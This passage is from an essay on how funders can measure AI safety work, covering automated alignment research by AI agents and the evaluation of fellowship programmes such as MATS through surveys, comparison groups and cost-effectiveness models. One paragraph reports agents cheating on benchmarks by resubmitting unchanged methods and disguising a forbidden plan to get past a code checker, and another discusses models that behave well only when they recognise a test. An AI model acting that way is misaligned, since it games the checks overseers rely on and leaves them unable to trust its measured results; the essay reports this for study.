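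The agents also never learned which benchmark Chen and colleagues had held back for each problem. On all ten held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model. In nearly all cases, the best methods also did better in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. So a funder that wants to reward a lower failure rate should use several different tests and keep at least one secret.

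For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At the rates the study gives, 48 hours of work by five agents costs about $960 in model fees, excluding the cost of the processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

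Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans had one attempt each and never saw a score. That is a large handicap when failing to improve even one benchmark reduces the total score to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result would have revised the idea and tried again, as the agents did.

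The agents' figure was also partly luck, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while each problem had only about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 2 points, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by around 3 points on average. The study also may not have included the strongest alignment researchers. Its safest conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible fixes quickly and cheaply once someone has defined the problem and built the tests.

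Even in this careful set-up, Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that checked their code. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its problem, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a best method.

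Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of situations it thinks are real, and never when it notices a test. If it notices 10 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 18 per cent. If training raises the share it notices to 60 per cent, the measured rate falls to 8 per cent, although the model is just as dangerous in use. A held-out test doesn't solve this, because the model may recognise that one too. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the trained model more aware of being tested. This rules out methods that clearly increase awareness, as long as the measure of awareness works.

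### Research without a score to climb

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

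The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents lacked judgement about which evidence would answer the question. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after tests that were too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, which was often apt, but responded mostly by adding caveats.

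Those AI reviews are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have been right each time. R-Judge had the same problem. Only a test that included some good papers would show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models may do better. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is striking because the main experiments in both studies used the same model, which did well when given a definition of success but badly when it had to come up with one.

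### What measurement may take from conceptual work

The main objection to scoring technical research is that it will shift money from conceptual work to measurable problems. Conceptual work includes asking what alignment would mean for systems more capable than people, which failures to expect, and what evidence would show that a system is safe. In the multitask model, a single worker's effort shifts in the same way.

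Safety may depend on the research that scoring leaves out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, in which neither people nor AI systems reliably notice mistakes. Even if no AI system sabotages the research, the results could look convincing but contain a serious error, and developers would then release a dangerous system in the belief that they had made it safe. A benchmark would not reveal the error if it lay in the reasoning that led people to choose that benchmark.

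Chen and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother building one. Somebody has to think of a failure before anyone can measure it. Burns and colleagues connect their experiments to the theoretical problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which researchers had described before there was an obvious way to test it.

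Measurable work dominates the main conferences, where Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. But these conferences favour experiments, and theorists often publish elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show that funders pulled anyone away from conceptual work. Showing that would require a record of what funders paid for before and after they began to reward measured results.

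One reply to the objection is that funders can judge theory by its own standards. Mathematicians can check a proof, such as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result on when pushing a measure too far does harm. But a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so a funder still has to judge whether the assumptions describe real AI systems. Funders can also wait to see whether anyone uses an idea, as Burns and colleagues used the earlier work. That is a reasonable test for a field over ten years, but the results come too late to inform the next grant to the person who had the idea. In the meantime, much conceptual work contains no theorem to check.

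Ren and colleagues reply more harshly that untested theory has a poor record. For most of the areas they studied, they set out plausible arguments for and against pursuing the work, then compared them with the data. The same arguments for studying hostile inputs apply to older tests that use misleading text and to jailbreaks. Yet one of the older tests had a correlation of 81.5 per cent with capability, while jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −31.4 per cent. They concluded that alignment theory had been counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research.

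Ren and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim. They chose and worded the arguments themselves, so they did not test predictions theorists had made in advance. They also measured whether benchmarks tracked capability among the models of 2024, which is not the main thing conceptual researchers are trying to find out. They accept that speculation can identify possible failures, and cite work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Their results are a good reason not to fund argument where an experiment could settle the question, but experiments cannot yet settle many of the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

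Automation could strengthen the case for funding conceptual work. If agents can improve a benchmark score for about a thousand dollars in model fees, funders have less reason to pay people to do it, and more reason to pay them to find new failures, design tests and notice when a result leaves the research question unanswered. A funder that kept counting improved scores would instead favour benchmark work, because grantees could use agents to produce as many improvements as it was willing to reward.

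## Following participants: alumni records, surveys and comparison groups

Training programmes can report what their participants went on to do, which is easier to check than a conceptual argument. LinkedIn usually shows whether a former fellow works at an AI safety organisation. It is much harder to find out whether that person would be working there without the programme.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the public claims of 17 training programmes. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or other non-participants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had said before a cohort began how it would measure success. She estimates that these programmes have received at least $70 million.

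### What the programmes report

MATS has published more alumni data than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) responded. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines the two groups to get 78 per cent, although "independently" may cover both people with research grants and people writing up ideas between jobs.

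Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. MATS also asked whether the publication would have happened without the programme, and 78 per cent said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Pooling those two answers makes the figure hard to use, because someone who answers "possibly" may still think they would have published anyway.

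Thirty per cent of the MATS alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most important number in the survey, since people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have reached the field without the programme. The worry is fair, but even eager newcomers can't easily find a mentor by themselves, and 72 per cent of the alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

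MATS has changed which alumni it covers with its figure of 80 per cent in the field. The call for its ninth programme limited the figure to those who graduated before 2025. The call for summer 2026 applied it to all alumni, and the call for autumn 2026 restored the limit. By then MATS counted over 500 researchers and over 200 papers.

Recent graduates need time to produce anything, as a record of fellows' papers shows. It appears in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website that analyses MATS's applications, mentors' ratings and alumni. The site names no author or publisher. Whoever wrote it had the programme's internal files and made recommendations for its next selection round, so it is probably the work of someone at MATS or close to it. The table combines the figures for each cohort's main programme and extension from the part called *Do application features predict post-program publications?*

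| Cohort | Fellows in the record | With at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 75 | 76% |
| Seventh | 73 | 77% |
| Eighth | 96 | 59% |
| Ninth | 87 | 14% |

Fellows in MATS's ninth cohort had had about six months to publish, while those in the sixth had had about two years, so the difference in their publication records doesn't show that the programme got worse. Programmes also count different things. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of the more than 200 people in its own fellowship have published work from it. The figure in MATS's survey is similar, at 68 per cent, but a LessWrong post counted as a publication in that survey.

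BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses on AI safety, claims on its website that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". On the same page, it says that it has over 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the 25 per cent applied to all alumni, it would represent about 2,500 people, a large part of the whole field. So either "impactful roles" includes a lot of other work or BlueDot means a smaller group of graduates. Thomas-Walters could find no definition, denominator or method for the figure, although BlueDot has raised $71 million and could afford to provide them.

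Much more usefully, the organisers of the 2022 alignment course from which BlueDot grew looked up the 342 people they had accepted and surveyed them in January 2024. About 18 had been working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were now doing so more or less full time. Of the 105 new people, 85 had already wanted such a career, and the organisers claimed only to have helped them get there sooner or do better. They thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. Estimating the course's effect from a simple before-and-after count would therefore have given a figure about five times as high as the organisers' own. They could also have looked up the roughly 100 applicants they had turned away in the same way.

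ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the engineering skills that technical AI safety research requires. At the end of the eighth course, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in the field, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA deserves credit for reporting this, because the placement rate would otherwise have looked like a result of the course. Another six participants were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which resulted directly from their attending. After the sixth course, in autumn 2025, 4 people held offers and 23 were applying for safety jobs or planning to. After the seventh, 24 were applying or planning to. These figures are mostly counts of intentions, like the changes of career plan counted by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

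AI Safety Camp, in which volunteers join research projects part-time, paid the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. The camp's organisers reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. In a passage quoted by Thomas-Walters, Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested, so those who became much more involved may not have needed it. If half of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway, the cost per researcher added by the camp doubles, to $24,000–$60,000.

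The camp is also the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. Thomas-Walters observes that richer programmes tend to disclose less. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the camp had commissioned its study because its fundraising was going badly, whereas better-funded programmes had little reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but hasn't published the results. Those investigations may well be better than anything public, but other donors can't use them, nor can applicants deciding between MATS and a job.

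### People who did not answer

If a fraction $r$ of alumni answers a survey, and a fraction $p$ of those who answer are working in the field, the true share for all alumni must lie between

$$rp \quad\text{and}\quad rp + (1-r)$$

As with the grants that Sempere could find little about, the lower bound counts everyone who didn't reply as a failure and the upper bound counts them all as successes. For MATS, $r$ is 0.46 and $p$ is 0.78, so the share working on alignment is between 36 and 90 per cent. Of the about 157 people who had finished the four programmes, 56 said they were working on alignment and 85 didn't reply. The same calculation for publications gives a range of 31 to 85 per cent.

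Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form about it, so the true figure is probably below 78 per cent. If half of the alumni who didn't respond were in the field, the figure would be 63 per cent.

Smaller follow-ups have the same difficulty. After their ten-week programme, some MATS fellows continue their research in an extension of about four months. MATS contacted the 36 people from the spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 took part in the follow-up. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, so the share for the whole group was between 31 and 81 per cent, depending on what the other 18 were doing. Three were unemployed, which puts the unemployment rate between 8 and 58 per cent. MATS regarded those three cases as partly its failure and planned more career coaching. Many fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab,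 one of the companies building the most advanced models, but MATS found none who had clearly succeeded.

The easiest remedy for missing survey responses is to look people up. Suppose MATS had searched for the 85 alumni who didn't respond and found 60 working in the field, 15 working outside it and no information on the other 10. The possible share of alumni working in the field would have narrowed from 36–90 per cent to 74–80 per cent. MATS said in 2024 that it was researching where each of its alumni worked, since this is usually public. Response rates can also be high if a programme surveys people before they leave. All 19 people who completed the first Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week part-time course, answered its final survey. But a survey at the end of a course can't cover participants' later careers, and the 19 don't include people who dropped out.

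For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS. He tentatively estimated that around 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, close to the figure MATS claims. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in the field, and he calls the result directional.

Misclassifying respondents can spoil a survey even when people answer it. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. The alumni section of the selection analysis classifies 106 of these people by current employer. Its table implies that about 95 per cent worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters would have to have worked at both. That overlap is too large to believe, even though some people on a company's safety team could reasonably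 fall into both categories. The commentary also ranks connections and a stronger CV above new skills as the main benefits of MATS, but in the table beside it skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by the CV with 30 and connections with 24.

### Asking insiders how they got there

Coefficient Giving has also asked people who already do valuable work how they came to it. Asya Bergal describes surveys in 2020 and 2023, each of a few hundred people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of leading technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from.

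In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, and 38 named the conferences of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do good as effectively as possible. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had 37 mentions. Each person could give four answers, so adding these numbers would count some people more than once.

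The answers are more convincing because respondents had no list prompting them to name a grantee. Some gave answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Bergal takes the results as evidence that deliberate efforts to influence careers often work. The results are good evidence that many people in the field came through these programmes and value them.

The survey results don't show how often the programmes work, because Coefficient only surveyed people who were in the field or looked likely to enter it. The 82 successes would be a rate of 8 per cent if university groups had reached 1,000 people, but under 1 per cent if they had reached 10,000. The true rate would be higher in both cases, because the survey didn't reach everyone in the field and so missed some successes. A funder would still need to know how many students attended to tell whether the successes came from an excellent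 programme or just a very large one.

Coefficient could learn more by also asking people outside the field, such as equally able graduates of the same universities, whether they had belonged to such a group. If membership were just as common among people who went into banking, the 82 mentions would be much weaker evidence that the groups change people's careers. Thomas-Walters cites one study by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) that compared people who had attended effective altruism conferences with those who had not, though it didn't use the conferences' admissions decisions.

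MATS had only six mentions in the 2023 survey, the latest that Bergal describes. That was the same number as the Centre for Effective Altruism and a now-closed fellowship for teenagers. MATS now takes about 120 people at a time, so the survey is of little use for judging the programmes that have grown most since then.

### Dividing the credit for one person

Sixty per cent of respondents could name a programme funded by Coefficient, partly because Coefficient funded so many programmes. Many people, like Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, have had help from more than one programme. Clay found that 139 of 647 fellows, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship, not counting introductory courses and student groups. A funder that adds up the alumni of all its grantees will therefore count many people two or three times.

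The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way of dividing such credit so that the shares add up to the total. It gives each programme the average of what it adds over every order in which the programmes could have arrived. Suppose somebody's chance of entering the field is 10 per cent without help, 30 per cent after a course, 40 per cent after a fellowship and 90 per cent after both. If $v$ stands for these chances, with $C$ for the course and $F$ for the fellowship, the course's share is

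$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(CF) - v(F)]$$

The course's share is half of 20 plus half of 50, or 35 percentage points. The fellowship's share is half of 30 plus half of 60, or 45 points. The shares add up to 80 points, which is how much the two programmes together raised the person's chances. If we instead credited each programme with the difference between the actual result and what would have happened without it, the course would get 50 points and the fellowship 60, for a total of 110.

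When two programmes do similar work, simple counterfactuals instead understate their combined effect. Suppose either programme alone would raise the chance from 10 to 70 per cent, and both together would raise it to 80. Each adds only 10 points to what the other would achieve alone, so their counterfactual claims sum to 20 points, although together they raised the chance by 70. Shapley values give each programme 35 points. But a funder deciding whether to close one of them should use the 10-point figure, because the other would still be running. Shapley values are suited to describing what a group of grants achieved, but they can badly mislead someone deciding what to fund next.

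The calculation also needs a probability for each combination of programmes, and nobody has these numbers. Two programmes require four probabilities, three require eight, and ten require 1,024, most of them for combinations that no one has tried. A funder can at least ask programmes for names, with participants' consent, so that it counts each person once.

Participants in different programmes also compete for the same jobs. A fellow who gets a job adds a person to the field only if the employer would otherwise have left it empty or hired someone worse. Suppose a fellowship raises its members' chance of getting a job by 30 percentage points, but two-thirds of those jobs would have gone to equally good people. The fellowship then adds 10 people to the field for every 100 fellows. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited has published anything on who would otherwise have filled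 its participants' jobs. The closest evidence she found was a report by 80,000 Hours of 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

This problem is probably growing. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers, but she does not list junior researchers. If she is right, a programme could keep a high placement rate while adding few people to the field.

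Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and doesn't claim that they could never have found jobs without it. If transformative AI is only a few years away, gaining a year of a good researcher's time could be worth a lot. To support this, MATS would need to show how many months sooner people entered the field. Its 2024 survey provides some evidence about publications. Ten per cent of alumni thought that MATS had brought theirs forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

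### Do application scores predict performance?

Rejected applicants are a fair comparison group only if they were about as promising as the people who got in. The MATS selection data give some idea of how well a programme can judge applicants' promise. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used grading by a language model to help narrow them to about 600, and individual mentors or groups of mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

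In earlier cohorts, applicants took a standard programming test from CodeSignal. One part of the analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares their scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

| Cohort | Chance that an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation of score with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
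|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

Test scores clearly correlated with admission, but among those admitted they did not predict mentors' ratings. The analysis's recommendation to drop the test or give it less weight may be right, but it goes beyond the evidence, because mentors only rate people who were admitted. In the eighth cohort, about 8 per cent of applicants with scores passed the bar. If the test alone had decided who passed, and its true correlation with performance across all applicants was a respectable 0.4, the correlation among those admitted would have been only about 0.17. With 70 people, that is hard to distinguish from zero.

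MATS also considered much besides the test, which lowers the correlation further. Applicants who got in with low scores were probably unusually good in other ways, such as research, and this can hide a real advantage of scoring well.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the test, education, background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores to predict mentors' ratings. Together, these features accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25 per cent in every cohort, which is wrong for the second and third. The true predictive power is probably lower than the calculated figures, because a model with many features and few people will fit some noise. The model's description suggests that it used five features for the first cohort and nine for each of the others. If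 so, the same number of features unrelated to the ratings would have accounted for about 9, 14 and 17 per cent of the variation on average.

Mentors' ratings are an uncertain measure of performance. They cover four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Later cohorts may have been no better than earlier ones, or mentors may give a typical fellow about 7 whatever the standard. A separate work test doesn't rely on mentors' ratings, and the combined application score didn't predict results on that test either. But only 87 people took it, and all had already passed several rounds of selection.

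Mentors have also made predictions about fellows, which MATS could score as Prieto scored Open Philanthropy's forecasts. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors thought that 77 per cent of the fellows they assessed could produce a top conference paper within a year, 41 per cent could receive a job offer from an AI safety team, and 16 per cent could found an organisation.

Thomas-Walters cites another test of early impressions, in which a senior researcher compared his early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings rose or fell by about 1.4 points out of ten. He had at first rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". Fellowship selectors, like conference reviewers, seem better at rejecting weak applicants than at ranking the rest, so rejected borderline applicants make a good comparison group.

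### Comparing people just above and just below the line

Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a programme's admission cutoff. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Eighteen months later, 55 per cent of those who scored 70 to 74 are in the field, compared with 40 per cent of those who scored 65 to 69. If the pattern among other applicants suggests that scoring five points higher would account for 3 percentage points of that gap without the fellowship, the fellowship's estimated effect is 12 percentage points. The two groups should otherwise be similar, because many of these applicants could have fallen on the other side of the cutoff if a slightly different reader had scored them.

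Economists and sociologists have used this approach to study research grants. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH grants. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggested that the effect was small because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. A companion study examined NIH fellowships for recent PhD graduates, who are more like MATS fellows. The gain was again about one publication, but this was a 20 per cent increase.

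Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, followed applicants for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Those who scored just above the funding cut-off went on to win more than twice as much further funding over eight years as those just below it, partly because those below it applied for less. A study that compared applicants on either side of an AI safety fellowship's cut-off would count the discouragement of rejected applicants as a benefit of the programme. It would also count the value of having the fellowship on a CV, which may help one person get a job ahead of another without making either a better researcher.

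MATS would be hard to study this way because no single cut-off decides who is admitted. The clearest numerical cut-off in 2026 was the composite score that advanced about 600 applicants to the final stage, but mentors rarely ranked anyone from the bottom of that group. Applicants just above the cut-off were therefore almost as unlikely to become fellows as those just below it, so comparing them would reveal very little about the fellowship. People on the waiting list who never received a place would be a better comparison group for the last people admitted. With about 63 such people per cohort, the group would reach a couple of hundred in a few years.

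Such a study would need little new data. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome and publications as a secondary one, because anyone can look up both without a survey. But applicants gave their details for selection, so a programme would need their consent or another legal basis to use the records in research. A commenter on her audit warned that a programme could run the comparison privately and release it only if the result was flattering. An outside team could prevent this by publishing its method before seeing any outcomes.

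### A lottery among borderline applicants

Randomisation removes the remaining doubt about whether the two groups were alike. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, has already run randomised trials of career advice. A fellowship could accept the clearly best applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots among the rest. It would then look up everyone in the draw 18 months later and compare those offered a place, including any who declined it, with those who weren't.

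The number of people required depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. A rise from 30 to 50 per cent entering the field requires about 90 in each group, and a rise from 30 to 40 per cent about 350. If MATS drew 30 of its 120 places from a pool of 60 borderline applicants, it would have enough people after three cohorts to detect the larger effect, but would need twelve for the smaller one. Courses with 30 participants would have to pool their results, which would mean agreeing on one definition of success. Coefficient has said that it is considering an internal project on clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes.

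Cost is the weakest objection to following up with rejected applicants. One commenter suggested paying them $50 each to say what they were doing now. At that rate, paying all 700 people in the larger trial would cost $35,000. Each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. Those two items alone came to about $3.2 million for 120 fellows.

Kidd objects because he expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years, and thinks that even slightly worse fellows could greatly reduce a cohort's value, particularly if they took places with the best mentors. A programme could partly address this by leaving those mentors out of the draw. For the other places, the loss should be small if selectors can't tell borderline applicants apart. But a trial that takes a year to fill and 18 months to follow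 up won't report before 2029, which may be too late to be of much use if Kidd's forecast is right. For anyone who shares his forecast, the past waiting lists are a better starting point, since 18 months have already passed for many of those applicants.

If two applicants look equally good, choosing between them on a small difference in score is already close to chance. A lottery at least treats them alike, though it may seem unfair to let chance decide somebody's career. The programme should tell applicants about the draw before they apply. It could also let the losers enter again, although admitting any of them to a later cohort would shrink the difference between the two groups.

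Many applicants who weren't selected would join other fellowships in the meantime, so the trial would measure what MATS adds when ARENA, BlueDot and the rest are also available. A funder deciding on MATS's next grant wants to know this. But the result could be close to zero even if the programmes were very valuable together, for the same reason that two programmes doing the same job each add only 10 points in the earlier example.

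Entering the field may be the wrong outcome to count, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Discussing the summer 2023 programme, MATS's staff thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of its impact. Cost-effectiveness models weight each year of research for quality to allow for such differences, but the weights are judgements. A trial could count something rarer, such as founding an important organisation, but it would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. MATS has had a little over 500 fellows in total. A funder who wanted to know whether it produces more founders would have to go through fellows' histories one by one.

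## Cost-effectiveness models and their assumptions

A cost per new researcher, such as the one Arb Research examined for AI Safety Camp, does not account for how good the researchers are, what they work on, or whether they start next year or in ten years. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that weight careers for these differences, in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion analysis of events for working researchers.

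### From a participant to a research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their productivity. The subject must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The modellers value other kinds of research by asking how many hours of it they would trade for one hour of this standard kind.

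The expected QARYs from one participant are

$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

Here $s$ is the weight for the type of researcher: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. $a$ is ability, with an average of 1. The other terms change over the 60 years after the programme starts: $h$ is the share of a full working year spent on research, $r$ is the relevance of the subject, $p$ is productivity compared with the person's peak, $d$ is the discount for delay, and $k$ is the chance that the person is still working in AI.

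A programme with $N$ participants that costs $C$ million dollars then yields

$$\frac{N\,(Q_{\text{with}} - Q_{\text{without}})}{C}$$

QARYs per million dollars. Because of the subtraction, a programme gets no credit for people who would have done the same work anyway.

The modellers start with a simple example in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a scientist, in which case they would do research from year 2 to year 60. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, the expected gain is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 for all ten, which is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

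They then replace these assumptions with more realistic ones. The table covers a $50,000 scheme that pays stipends to undergraduates who have found opportunities to do safety research.

| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Chances of each type of research career | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 17 | 340 |

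The 28 QARYs in the first row, at 1.16 per student, imply about 24 students, so the scheme costs roughly $2,000 per student. The second row depends on each student's chances of pursuing safety seriously, entering a top PhD programme and getting a job at a strong institution. The weight of 10 for professors matters a great deal here, because a 5 per cent chance of becoming one counts as much as a 50 per cent chance of becoming a scientist.

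The last step divides the benefit by more than 50, largely because the modellers value research a year from now 20 per cent less than research today. A year of research done eight years from now therefore counts as about 0.17 of a year ($0.8^8$), and one twenty years from now counts as about 0.01. They argue for this discount on the grounds that new subfields tend to grow exponentially, which gives early researchers unusual influence. They think a discount rate of 30 per cent is also plausible, but acknowledge that others expect the most useful safety work to need more advanced models, which would favour a lower or even negative rate.

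### Programmes compared with funding a researcher

The modellers compared their results with two hypothetical grants, one paying a scientist for a year and the other paying a PhD student for five years. Each grant would move a very able person from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The modellers consider trojan research ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness.

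| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
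| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Atlas does badly mainly because it was expensive, at around $80,000 per participant in the model's early figures. It also had aims besides AI safety, which the model doesn't count. MLSS, which the Center for AI Safety ran itself, did little to change what its participants later worked on.

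The score for the social is hard to believe. About 300 people came, so the model's estimate works out at around half a QARY per person. A commenter who examined the code found that the estimate came from an assumed rise of about 25 per cent in the relevance of attendees' research, and asked where that figure had come from. Even if the estimate is right, a funder can't spend a million dollars on socials at one conference and expect 29,000 QARYs. The modellers made much the same point when they declined to conclude that prizes and workshops were not worth running.

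### What the critics found

Some readers of the student analysis thought the two baselines were much too high. One couldn't see how a year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 research years. The reply was that the hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on a subject ten times as relevant, which gives 100. Discounting within the year and a small adjustment for productivity bring this down to 84. The PhD student's figure is much lower because a PhD student's labour counts for a tenth of a scientist's in the model, and because a student halfway through a PhD is only about half as productive as at their peak.

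The comparison is uneven because it assumes that a funder can reliably find a scientist of ten times average ability, while the student programmes recruit people with an average ability of about 0.9 to 1.5. With a scientist of average ability, the baseline falls from 84 to 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per million dollars, and even MLSS does slightly better.

Another commenter couldn't find the tenfold ability in the code. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and the commenter printed the average and found that it was also 1. Nobody in the thread answered this. An ability of 1 and a relevance of 10 cannot produce 84 QARYs from one person in one year, so the extra factor of ten must enter the calculation somewhere else. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is hard for outsiders to change the assumption without knowing where it is in the code.

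A third reader asked which important inputs were the center's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. The analysis mixes surveys of people who run such programmes with the views of the center's staff, and the modellers then adjusted the numbers to make them consistent. They say most inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". Atlas's organisers were too busy to help, so the modellers tried to be optimistic where they were unsure about other people's programmes.

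### How a ranking reverses

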